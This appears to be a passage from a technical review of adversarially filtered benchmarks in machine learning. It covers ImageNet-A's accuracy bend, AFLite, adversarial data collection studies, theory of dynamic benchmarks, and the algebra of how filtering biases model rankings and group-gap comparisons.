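*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on a range of test sets, including ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on standard photographs of the same classes scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on the standard photographs came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

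The researchers attribute the bend to the filtering. On test sets built without model filtering, accuracy fell less to begin with, but better models closed the gap slowly.

A simplified case shows how filtering produces this shape. Suppose that ResNet-50 classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly and a builder keeps the other 10. Suppose also that a better model gets everything right that a worse model does, and more. A model with 60 correct answers out of 100 then scores zero on the kept photographs, and so does one with 85. A model with 91 correct answers scores 10 per cent, and one with 95 scores 50 per cent. If a is a model's accuracy on the whole pool and a₀ is ResNet-50's, the score on the kept photographs is:

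max(0, (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀))

The line is flat up to a₀ and then rises by 10 points for every point of ordinary accuracy. Real errors aren't perfectly nested, and ImageNet-A's photographs come from a different source than the standard ones, but the slope is close to what Taori and colleagues observed. Part of both the initial collapse and the fast recovery therefore comes from how the set was built.

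#### Measuring robustness around the bend

The bend also complicates the measurement of robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80 per cent on a standard test to 75 per cent on a harder one, while another falls from 90 to 76. The second has the higher score on the harder test, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers define a model's effective robustness as

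ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder test, and β gives the accuracy on the harder test that one would expect from acc₁. They estimate β from 78 models that nobody had designed or trained specially for robustness. A model that does as well as expected has an effective robustness of zero.

For ImageNetV2, a careful re-creation of the original ImageNet test, β is a straight line on suitably scaled axes and fits almost perfectly. A single line can't fit ImageNet-A because it would pass below the weakest and strongest models and above those near ResNet-50. The filter alone would then make models at both ends seem robust and those in the middle seem fragile. The researchers therefore fitted the line in two pieces, one on each side of ResNet-50's accuracy.

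With this correction, robustness on ImageNet-A still had almost no correlation with robustness to synthetic corruptions (0.02) and a weak negative correlation with robustness to deliberately chosen pixel changes (−0.12). On ImageNetV2, which used no adversary model, the correlations were also weak (0.25 and −0.04). The finding that synthetic tests poorly predict robustness on real photographs therefore doesn't depend on the filtering.

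The small gains from the training methods are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues tested these methods on ResNet-50, which is at the bend, where even a useful method may have little visible effect. Some of the gains may also come from better classification in general. In Taori and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix scored 78.6 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76.1 per cent for a plain one.

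Taori and colleagues compare the fast recovery on ImageNet-A with BERT's rapid success on SWAG, and conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models. Researchers still use ImageNet-A, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which tests models that link images with text. But the scores in the table are a poor guide to what current models can do, because they are old and accuracy rose steeply among the better models.

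### Training on what a filter keeps

Training a model on the items a filter keeps is another way to find out what the filter removed. If it removed mainly shortcuts, the model should do better on tests where those shortcuts fail.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* reports such an experiment with AFLite, which removes items whose labels simple classifiers can easily predict. The researchers trained RoBERTa on three versions of SNLI: the full training set, the 182,000 pairs left by a fairly mild run of AFLite, and 182,000 random pairs. They then tested each model, without further training, on datasets from other sources. One of these, HANS, tests whether a model labels one sentence as following from another because the two share words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge".

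| Test (accuracy, %) | Full set | Random pairs | AFLite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: same words, different meaning | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS: second sentence repeats a run of words from the first | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS: second sentence repeats a whole grammatical unit | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Diagnostic questions: world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests: competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
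| Stress tests: noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

Training on the AFLite pairs clearly helped on HANS, although scores for repeated grammatical units varied widely between training runs. This is good evidence that AFLite had removed many pairs from which a model learns to rely on shared words. On the other diagnostic and stress tests, models trained on the filtered and full sets scored within three points of each other, and neither was consistently better. When the researchers trained the models further on each round of Adversarial NLI, the model that had started from AFLite's pairs beat the one that had started from the full set by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points.

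AFLite discarded a good deal of ImageNet data that helped a model classify the hard photographs in ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier than ResNet-50, scored 20.6 per cent on ImageNet-A after training on all of ImageNet, but 10.4 per cent after training on the 40 per cent of images that AFLite kept. It scored 8.5 per cent after training on a random 40 per cent, so the filtered set was slightly more useful than a random set of the same size.

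### A randomised trial of adversarial writing

When people write items to fool a model, it is hard to tell whether the results come from the method, the writers or the texts they worked from. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by randomly assigning crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. In all, 741 workers wrote questions about the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, five questions per passage. Everyone received the same base pay, and workers facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

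The researchers then built three matching training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. Three random questions by the same group, whether or not they had fooled BERT, went into the second, and three ordinary questions went into the third.

Adversarial training data usually improved models' scores on other adversarial tests. One such test used questions that an earlier project had collected by trying to fool RoBERTa. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT answered 21.9 per cent of them exactly right, compared with 12.8 per cent for one trained on ordinary questions.

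The result was mostly reversed on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and by more than 10 points on six of them. On one set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1 per cent after ordinary training and 23.5 per cent after training on questions that had fooled BERT. The adversarial questions often helped on DROP, a test of numerical and other reasoning over text, but DROP's questions were also collected adversarially.

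Models usually did better when trained on a random sample of the adversarial group's questions than when trained only on the ones that had fooled a model. Selection had also changed the mix of topics. Only 50 of the held-out questions that had fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in the matching ordinary set. The researchers suggest that BERT may have been good at dates, and that workers noticed this and asked about other things.

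### Many rounds of collection

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round of collection, which leaves open whether the benefits appear only after many rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference, all based on the same ten paragraphs so that models could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, and other workers checked the labels.

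For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool a model. They dropped 21 because too many people disagreed with the label.

Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, training on data from the regularly retrained model was more effective, with 84.4 per cent accuracy and 26 per cent fewer errors than with ordinary data. Human accuracy was 93.2 per cent. The advantage carried over to ALBERT, a different language model, which reached 85.8 per cent when trained on these data and 83.1 per cent when trained on ordinary data. The adversarial sentences were also more varied, and a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair predicted the label less accurately.

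The gain didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and part of MNLI, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the model they started from. The two studies are therefore compatible. Long-running adversarial collection can improve coverage of a narrow domain, but neither study found a general gain in robustness on unrelated tests.

Both studies used models that learn a task from thousands of labelled examples. Developers train and use current language models differently, so the size of these effects may not carry over to them.

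#### Why later rounds may stop helping

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask how much such a process can improve models even under ideal conditions. They assume that a perfect model exists, that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on whatever data they receive, and that writers can find all of a model's errors. Each round mixes the original data with the errors of every earlier model, and the final answer is a majority vote among the models.

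They prove that three rounds can reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε². A version of the argument is easy to follow if the original data already represent all the cases of interest. A vote among three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

- The first model errs on at most a share ε of cases. These errors make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can get at most 2ε of them wrong. Both models therefore err together on at most 2ε² of cases.
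- The first model's errors make up a third of the last round's data, so the last model can get at most 3ε of them wrong. Those two models err together on at most 3ε².
- The second model errs on at most 2ε of all cases, because the original data made up half of its training data. The last model can get at most 3ε of those errors wrong, so the two err together on at most 6ε².

The vote is therefore wrong on at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1 per cent, that is 0.11 per cent.

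Running more rounds does not guarantee a lower order of error than this. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error can remain at ε²/8 or above however long the process runs. Each old error makes up a smaller share of the mixture as the errors of new models are added, so a new model can repeat an old mistake and still meet its target of ε.

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 50 times on SNLI. They used only items that an existing model could label correctly, so zero error was possible, but the error levelled off above zero on both datasets. A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. It can reach an error of the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of data collection.

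Wrong labels make the outlook worse. No model can learn to predict random labels, so writers keep finding "errors" among those items. If the share of random labels is larger than ε, the randomly labeled items can become a substantial part of the data.

These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out gains like those Wallace and colleagues found over 20 rounds. But they give reason to doubt that a collection process will keep improving models simply because it keeps finding their errors.

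### What a shared failure leaves unexplained

When DenseNet and vision transformers also misclassify photographs selected using ResNet-50, that is good evidence of a shared failure. The cause could still be the models' design, the photographs they were all trained on, or how the builders chose the test images.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and noticed several likely causes of the failures. Classifiers seemed to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. When the researchers changed the colours in a photograph of an object that a classifier had confidently labelled a banana, the classifier gave the right answer, so colour was at least part of the problem in that photograph. They also pre-trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of places, because earlier work suggested it would then detect different visual features.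 It scored only 1.56 per cent, but it had also been trained on ImageNet before the test, so ImageNet could still be a common cause.

Scores on the final test set don't measure how often such failures occur. About 11 per cent of the dragonfly photographs got through the ResNet-50 filter, but this isn't an accurate failure rate. The filter removed any photograph that ResNet-50 got right in even one crop, which lowers the figure, while unclear photographs and wrong user labels raise it. The researchers then kept 80 photographs, about one in a thousand of the originals, chosen for clarity and for a variety of errors. A model's score on those 80 would be the same if the pool had contained ten times as many easy photographs, because the filter would have removed them all.

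## The arithmetic of keeping only the items a model gets wrong

Like ImageNet-A, any test made from a model's errors leaves out the items the model got right. Simple algebra shows that including those items can reverse the ranking of two models, or of two social groups. The model may also get some of the kept items right if it is tested again.

### Kept and excluded items

Let W be the share of the candidate pool that a filter excludes. A model's accuracy on the whole pool is the average of its accuracy on the kept items and on the excluded items, weighted by the size of each part. The same holds for the difference D between two models:

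D(pool) = (1 − W) × D(kept) + W × D(excluded)

Li gives this identity for any metric that averages over items. In an invented example, a filter keeps 100 items from a pool of 1,000, so W is 0.9. Two models, X and Y, then answer every item in the pool:

| Correct answers | Model X | Model Y | X's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kept items | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 900 excluded items | 828 | 810 | +2 |
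| Whole pool | 868 | 855 | +1.3 |

The identity gives the same result: 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3. Anyone who sees only the kept items will conclude that Y is better, though X answers 13 more items correctly overall. A smaller lead on the excluded items would also be enough to put X ahead. X is five answers behind on the kept items, so it needs only six more correct answers than Y among the other 900.

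If nobody has tested the two models on the excluded items, D(excluded), the difference between their scores on those items, could be anything from −100 to +100 points. When W, the excluded share of the pool, is above one half, the kept items can't settle which model is better on the whole pool. Even if one model gets every kept item right and the other gets none, the first gains only (1 − W) × 100 points on the pool, and the second could gain more than that on the excluded items. Li proves a version of this for tests in which models rank candidate answers.

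When a failure screen uses a single adversary model, the builder knows how that model did on both parts of the pool. It scored zero on the kept items and 100 per cent on the excluded ones. Any other model must therefore do at least as well as the adversary on the kept items and no better on the excluded ones. Suppose the adversary answered 900 of 1,000 items correctly and a newer model gets 40 of the 100 kept items right. The newer model does far better on the kept items, but it does worse on the whole pool if it misses more than 40 of the 900 items the adversary got right.

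### The cost of a model's own vote

A panel filter uses several models to select items, but each model still influences which items it is tested on. Li worked out the direction of this influence exactly.

Suppose a filter keeps an item if fewer than r panel members answer it correctly. For a given member, let t be the number of other members who answer the item correctly.

- If t is r − 2 or less, the filter keeps the item whatever the remaining member answers.
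- If t is r or more, the filter drops the item whatever the remaining member answers.
- If t is exactly r − 1, the remaining member decides. The filter keeps the item if that member gets it wrong and drops it if that member gets it right.

If an outside model replaces the member, the set of kept items changes only where t is r − 1 and the two models disagree. Of those items, the ones the member got wrong drop out of the test, and the ones the outside model got wrong are added.

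Let the member have k correct answers on the n items kept with its own vote. If the swap removes e of its failures and adds s of its successes, its score changes from

k / n to (k + s) / (n − e + s)

Removing wrong answers or adding right ones can't lower the share that is correct, so a panel member never scores higher with its own vote than it would with the outsider voting in its place. This holds for any panel, threshold and pool, as long as some items remain.

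This invented example has a panel of four models (P, Q, R and S) and an outside model, T. The filter keeps an item if fewer than half of the four answer it correctly, so r is 2.

| Item | Correct among Q, R and S | P | T | Kept with P voting | Kept with T voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | right | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | wrong | right | yes | no |
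| 4 | 1 | right | wrong | no | yes |
| 5 | 1 | wrong | wrong | yes | yes |
| 6 | 2 | right | right | no | no |

P and T each answer three of the six items correctly, but whichever model is on the panel scores lower on the items the filter keeps. With P on the panel, the filter keeps items 1, 2, 3 and 5, and P scores 25 per cent while T scores 50. With T on the panel instead, the filter keeps item 4 rather than item 3, and P scores 50 per cent while T scores 25.

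The failure screen is the extreme case, where r equals 1. The models used for screening get every kept item wrong, so the penalty reduces their scores to zero.

The proof applies only when the answers used to select the items are also the answers scored. If the builder runs P again or scores a related model, some answers will differ, and algebra no longer determines the direction of the effect. The new answers will still tend to score lower if they are wrong on the same items. Li measured such penalties on existing benchmarks, and in Phang and colleagues' experiments no model rose in the ranking when the adversary came from the same pre-trained base.

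The proof also does not guarantee that a voting model will fall in the ranking. It compares one model's scores on two versions of a test, and the other models' scores may change too.

### How a group gap can vanish or reverse

The own-vote penalty makes comparisons between models unfair. Keeping only the items a model gets wrong can also distort comparisons between social groups, even when only one model is tested.

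A hypothetical pool has 1,000 items about group A and 1,000 about group B. An adversary model gets 100 of the group A items and 200 of the group B items wrong, so its error rates are 10 and 20 per cent, a gap of 10 percentage points. A failure screen keeps only those 300 items. On them, the adversary's error rate is 100 per cent for both groups, so the gap is zero.

An evaluated model has the same error totals in the pool, but not always on the same items:

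| Evaluated model's errors | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Kept items | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Excluded items | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

The model is 10 points worse for group B in the pool, but it appears to be 20 points worse for group A on the kept items.

The reversal occurs because the kept items measure a different quantity. For each group, the error rate on the kept items is

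(errors that both models make) / (errors that the adversary makes)

The evaluated model's error rate on the kept items is the share of the adversary's errors that it repeats. This share can be higher for group A than for group B because group A's items contain wrong labels or confusing sentences that cause errors in most models, while errors on group B's items vary more from model to model. Neither of these differences shows which group the evaluated model serves worse.

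The measured gap between the groups depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. If the evaluated model made exactly the same errors as the adversary, it would err on all the kept items and show no gap. If its errors were independent of the adversary's within each group, it would err on about 10 per cent of A's kept items and 20 per cent of B's, which is the correct gap. A tester who sees only the kept items can't tell how much of the result comes from the overlap and how much from the model's treatment of the groups.

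#### What the rejected candidates preserve

Readers can easily calculate the gap between the adversary's error rates for the two groups if the builder reports how many candidates the screen rejected. The screen kept 100 items and rejected 900 for group A, and kept 200 and rejected 800 for group B, so the adversary's error rates were 100 / (100 + 900) = 10 per cent and 200 / (200 + 800) = 20 per cent.

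These counts give only upper and lower limits on the evaluated model's error rates. The model made at least 60 errors for group A, and would have made 960 if it had also failed on all 900 excluded items. Its error rate is therefore between 6 and 96 per cent for A and between 8 and 88 per cent for B, and these ranges overlap almost completely.

A builder may balance the groups by dropping 100 of B's kept items at random. This leaves 100 items per group and removes the two-to-one ratio that reflected the adversary's gap. The evaluated model should still err on about 40 per cent of B's remaining items, so balancing doesn't correct the reversal.

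Balancing can also mislead a reader who knows the number of rejected candidates but not the number dropped afterwards. That reader would calculate the adversary's error rate for B as 100 / (100 + 800), or 11.1 per cent, and find a gap of about one point instead of ten. The builder can avoid this by publishing the counts from before and after balancing.

### Regression to the mean

So far each model has had one fixed answer per item. But many models choose their words partly at random, so a filter that runs such a model once will keep some items that the model got wrong only by chance.

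Suppose a dataset builder has 1,000 questions, each with a stereotyped answer and a correct answer that goes against the stereotype. A model picks between the two at random. The builder runs the model once and keeps the roughly 500 questions it gets wrong. The model's score on these questions is 0 per cent by construction, but if the builder runs the model on them again, it will score about 50 per cent. With 500 questions, chance would move that second score by only about four points either way.

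The model is the same in both runs. If a developer had adjusted it between them, they might credit the adjustment with a 50-point improvement. A reader might take the original score of zero as proof of severe prejudice, although the model favours neither answer across the pool.

This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one noisy measure to be less extreme on another. Shanks (2016) describes in *Regressive research* how it misled psychologists who study unconscious perception. They selected participants who had scored at or below chance on a test of awareness, and treated good performance on another task as evidence of unconscious processing. Measurement errors tend to cancel out across a whole group but not in a subgroup chosen for its low scores, so some of the "unaware" participants had scored low on the awareness test because of bad luck.

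According to Shanks, a case that lies z standard deviations from the mean on the first measure is expected to lie r × z standard deviations from the mean on the second, where r is the correlation between the two measures. Regression to the mean is therefore complete when r is 0 and absent when r is 1.

A similar formula applies to a filtered test. Let p be the probability that the model gives the stereotyped answer to a particular question on any one run. The builder keeps a share of the pool equal to the average of p. The share on which two independent runs would both give the stereotyped answer is the average of p². On a rerun of the kept questions, the expected share of stereotyped answers is therefore

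(average of p²) / (average of p)

Three invented pools have the same average of 50 per cent but behave very differently:

| Questions in the pool | Stereotyped answers in the pool | Stereotyped answers when the kept questions are rerun |
|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Half have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.1 | 50% | 82% |
| Half have p = 1, half have p = 0 | 50% | 100% |

In the middle row, the filter finds many questions on which the model leans towards the stereotype, along with some on which it gave the stereotyped answer by chance. A builder can remove most of the chance results by running the model several times. If the builder keeps only questions that drew the stereotyped answer three times in a row, the expected share of stereotyped answers on a fourth run rises to about 90 per cent. In the top row, that share stays at 50 per cent however many runs the builder requires,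 because the model does not lean towards the stereotype.

A rerun corrects for luck in the first set of answers, but it doesn't give the rate in the pool. The 82 per cent in the middle row is a fair estimate for the kept questions, but the rate in the pool is 50 per cent.

#### When errors do not regress

The bottom row describes a model that always gives the same answers, so on a rerun it will repeat every error and score zero again. Language models come close to this at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that makes them choose the most probable next word each time. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent of items ever changed outcome when rerun at this setting.

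An error that repeats across runs can still depend on the prompt's exact wording. In the same audit, rewording the prompts had an effect roughly 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning them unchanged. To find out whether a failure is robust, a builder should therefore reword the prompt as well as rerun it.

Models that reason at length before answering are less predictable, because developers usually run them at a higher temperature to get the best accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that such a model may get the same item right on one run and wrong on another, so testers often run small benchmarks several times. One widely used index ran a set of 30 mathematics problems ten times. Repeats reduce the noise in each answer, but they don't add independent problems.

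*Humanity's Last Exam* shows the effect of such noise. Models of the time scored above zero on the finished test despite its filter. The researchers attribute these scores to inconsistent guessing and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Selection can also raise the error rate of a model that wasn't used to choose the questions. If q is that model's probability of giving the stereotyped answer to a question, its expected rate on the kept questions is the average of p × q divided by the average of p. This equals its rate on the full pool only if p and q are uncorrelated across questions. If both models tend to give the stereotyped answer to the same questions, the second model does worse on the kept questions than on the full pool.

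*Beat the AI* (2020) measured how far a model's errors persist when it is retrained. Its researchers collected three adversarial sets of reading-comprehension questions, each using a different model as the adversary. They then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models scored zero on their own sets by design. The retrained copies gave exactly the right answer to 10.7 per cent (BiDAF, an older model), 19.7 per cent (BERT) and 15.7 per cent (RoBERTa) of the development questions.

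Between 80 and 89 per cent of the failures therefore recurred, so most weren't accidents of a single training run. But a model that scores 15 per cent on such a set may be no better than the adversary, since retraining alone can produce a gain of that size.

### What makes a rate recoverable

A test can deliberately include extra items that a model gets wrong and still give a correct failure rate. Opinion pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small province and then give each of them less weight. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* says that every member of the population must have a known probability of selection, but that these probabilities can differ. IOS Regensburg's *Probability* adds that none of them can be zero.

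Let π be an item's probability of selection, and let x be 1 if the evaluated model gets the item wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With N items in the pool, the estimated error rate is

(1 / N) × sum of (x / π) over the selected items

An item with a selection probability π of 0.1 enters the test one time in ten and is counted ten times when it does. On average it contributes exactly x, the same as if the tester had run the whole pool.

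The builder could repair the group-gap example by keeping a random tenth of the items that the adversary got right, instead of discarding them all. This gives 90 items for group A and 80 for group B. The evaluated model should err on about 4 of the 90 and 12 of the 80.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all the adversary's failures (π = 1) | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Errors among the sampled remainder (π = 0.1) | 4 of 90 | 12 of 80 |
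| Unweighted error rate | 64 / 190 = 33.7% | 92 / 280 = 32.9% |
| Weighted error rate | (60 + 40) / 1,000 = 10% | (80 + 120) / 1,000 = 20% |

The gap almost disappears in the unweighted rates, but the weighted rates recover it from 470 items instead of 2,000. The weighted rates' standard errors would be about two points for group A and three for group B, because each sampled error counts ten times. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of this kind when a model that needs less compute chooses which items to test, because the plain average of the chosen items is biased.

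Reweighting can't repair a failure screen. The screen gives every item that the adversary got right a π of zero, so none of those items are in the test to receive a weight. Li notes the same limit for any rule that removes items with certainty. A model that answers at random gives every question some chance of selection, but the builder would need many runs to estimate that chance for each question.

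Builders can sometimes work with levels of difficulty instead of individual probabilities. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) measured each image's difficulty by the average error of earlier models, then increased the share of hard images in several collections. A model's accuracy on the original pool is the sum of p(h) × R(h) over all difficulty levels h, where p(h) is the share of the pool at level h and R(h) is the model's accuracy at that level. The calculation works if the images at each level are still a fair sample of the original ones at that level.

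One network trained on the image set CIFAR10 had an accuracy of 69.05 per cent on the harder test set. The weighted calculation predicted 76.42 per cent on the original distribution, and direct testing gave 76.69. The method was less accurate after the researchers balanced the object classes among the hard images, which changed the mix within each level. It then predicted 78.75 per cent for a simple network on photographs of clothing, while the true figure was 74.97.

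Even perfect weights recover only the rate in the candidate pool. If that pool doesn't represent the questions people will put to a model, the recovered rate won't either. *Humanity's Last Exam* logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000, or about 19 per cent, stumped the models. That percentage doesn't measure how often models fail on academic questions, because experts were competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes by writing difficult ones, and an attempt may be a revised version of a question that a model had already answered.

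## Experiments that change the models used as filter

The algebra of selection gives the direction of a panel member's penalty but not its size, and it doesn't cover models that are only related to the adversary. Researchers measure these effects by building the same test several times with different models as the filter and comparing the results. Phang and colleagues were the first to do this systematically, with 18 adversary models and four datasets. In November 2026, Li did it for the kind of panel filter used to build newer benchmarks.

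### Eighteen adversary models

Phang and colleagues used each of their 18 language models both as an adversary and as an evaluated model. The weakest was a small model trained on about a million words, and the largest was a version of DeBERTa with about 1.5 billion parameters. The inference items came from MNLI and SNLI, and the multiple-choice questions, which need everyday knowledge, came from Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

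Earlier projects ran AFLite on a whole dataset before dividing it into training and test items, so the evaluated models also learned from filtered data. Phang and colleagues filtered only the test items. In each round, they trained the linear classifiers on training items and used them to predict the labels of the test items. They removed every test item that at least 75 per cent of the classifiers labelled correctly. The evaluated models still trained on ordinary data, so any fall in their scores had to come from the choice of test items.

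The researchers also trained the adversary separately from the evaluated model, even when both started from the same pre-trained base. They tuned the adversary on a tenth of the training data for MNLI and SNLI, and on 5,000 items for Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They trained the evaluated model on nearly all the training data. They ran each step three times with different random choices and averaged the results.

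Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Filtering with DeBERTa v3 Large, the strongest model, produced the MNLI test on which no model scored above 45 per cent. The effect was milder on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance. The researchers suspect that these questions were harder to begin with, so there were fewer easy ones for the classifiers to remove.

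A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversaries grew stronger. One possible reason is that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. A weak adversary removes the items that such a rule gets right and keeps those the rule gets wrong, so other weak models score below chance on them. A stronger adversary can label many of these items correctly, so it removes them too.

### Why the rankings changed

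The ranking of the models depended on which adversary filtered the data. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with the strongest adversaries scrambled the order. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the adversary.

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations. Adversarial filtering may produce data that can't rank models reliably, or a stronger adversary may leave a larger share of items that no model can solve, so that all scores move closer to chance level and the ranking becomes more random. On the hardest version of MNLI, the models scored between about 35 and 45 per cent, with an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbouring models. If two models truly differ by 0.6 points and their errors are independent, a test of 1,000 such items will rank them in the wrong order about 39 per cent of the time.

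The ranking on the full MNLI test was also easy to change, because the seven best models scored within 1.7 points of each other. The same seven were spread over 13.2 points on Cosmos QA. The rankings therefore changed most where the models' original scores were closest.

When the adversary and the evaluated model shared a pre-trained base, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Noise does not explain this, because random reordering should move a mid-ranked model up about as often as down. A larger test would therefore reduce the noise without removing the penalty. The researchers had tuned the two copies of the base separately, so the filter never used the evaluated model's own answers. All 18 models learned each task from the same training data, so the errors shared by the two copies most likely come from pre-training.

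#### Tests written by people

The researchers trained models on ordinary data for each task, then repeated part of the analysis on Adversarial NLI and on AdversarialQA, the three sets of reading questions from *Beat the AI*. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, about half of the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones scored clearly above it. In the later rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, and RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those rounds, scored well below chance. The AdversarialQA sets were also harder for all models when people had written them against a stronger adversary.

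These results are weaker evidence than those from the filtering experiments, because the human writers had tried to fool only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Neither was among the strongest filters, which had distorted the rankings most. In a 2022 workshop abstract, Phang and colleagues added a perturbation method, TextFooler, which swaps words in existing items until a model gets them wrong. They again found that the tests became harder and the rankings unstable.

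### Annotator agreement on the kept items

Five people labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item was accepted only if at least three of them agreed on its label. Phang and colleagues used these labels to check which items the filter kept. The table gives the average share of annotators who agreed on an item's label.

| Adversary model | MNLI, removed in first round (%) | MNLI, kept (%) | SNLI, removed in first round (%) | SNLI, kept (%) |
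|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full test set) | – | 88.5 | – | 88.1 |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 90.4 | 87.2 | 89.8 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 91.0 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 90.8 | 75.4 | 89.7 | 75.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.6 | 73.2 | 89.6 | 73.2 |

On the full MNLI test set, about 4.4 of five annotators on average agreed on the label. On the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, the average was about 3.7, and an item needed at least three to be in the dataset. The items removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering.

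Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers could not tell which. In any of these cases, accuracy against a single official label is a poor measure, because a model can lose a point for an answer that two in five people gave. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for disputed items and testing how well models predict the spread of human answers.

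They also suggest filtering with several models at once to reduce the penalty for any one of them. This would not solve the problem of disputed labels, because filtering favoured low-agreement items whichever adversary the researchers used.

### Panels of different sizes

In the 2021 experiments, a single model did the filtering, and most of the models were text encoders tuned for one task at a time. Newer benchmarks often use a panel of general-purpose language models instead. Li studied such panels by reusing stored answers from more than 120 models on the 1,140 programming tasks of BigCodeBench, and from 75 systems on MMLU, the four-option knowledge test from which MMLU-Pro takes many of its questions.

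Li drew 100 random panels of each size and applied the published filtering rules. To measure how much a member's own vote lowers its score, Li replaced the member with an outside model and scored the member on the items that the new panel kept. Li then put the member back, replaced a different member with the same outside model, and scored the original member again. The penalty is the difference between the two scores.

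With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.07 percentage points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. Larger panels reduced the loss, because each model's vote is less likely to decide whether an item stays. On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halved the loss, which was 0.39 points with 96 models. On MMLU, the loss fell more slowly, from about 9.8 points with four models to 1.03 with 64.

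Adding models to the panel shrank the penalty from a member's own vote, but not the additional loss from its relatives' votes. Li sorted the models by name into lines, such as Llama-2 or Qwen, and measured how much more a member lost when its relatives on the panel voted too. The additional loss was 0.09 to 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and 0.25 to 1.26 points on MMLU. A larger random panel also contains more members of the same line.

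#### Answers and models that did not vote

BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with detailed technical documentation and one with a short instruction in ordinary language. Li could therefore filter on one set of answers and score the other, a case that the own-vote proof does not settle. With eight models on the panel, members lost 4.05 points on the answers used to filter and 1.24 on the other set. About a third of the penalty carried over across panel sizes from 4 to 64, whichever format was used to filter. This suggests that most of the penalty is specific to the answers used and the rest reflects what the model finds difficult. Li cautions that the two formats share their models and tasks, so the comparison is not an independent rerun.

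Li next looked for a penalty on models that had not voted. One set of eight-member panels was concentrated, with four members from the same line. A matching set kept one of the four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from lines not yet on the panel. Non-voting models from the concentrated line scored 0.66 points lower, relative to unrelated models of similar ability, on the items the concentrated panel chose. Li found this disadvantage in six of the seven lines tested, ranging from 0.33 to 1.0 points. Li had decided in advance to class an overall effect below one point as small.

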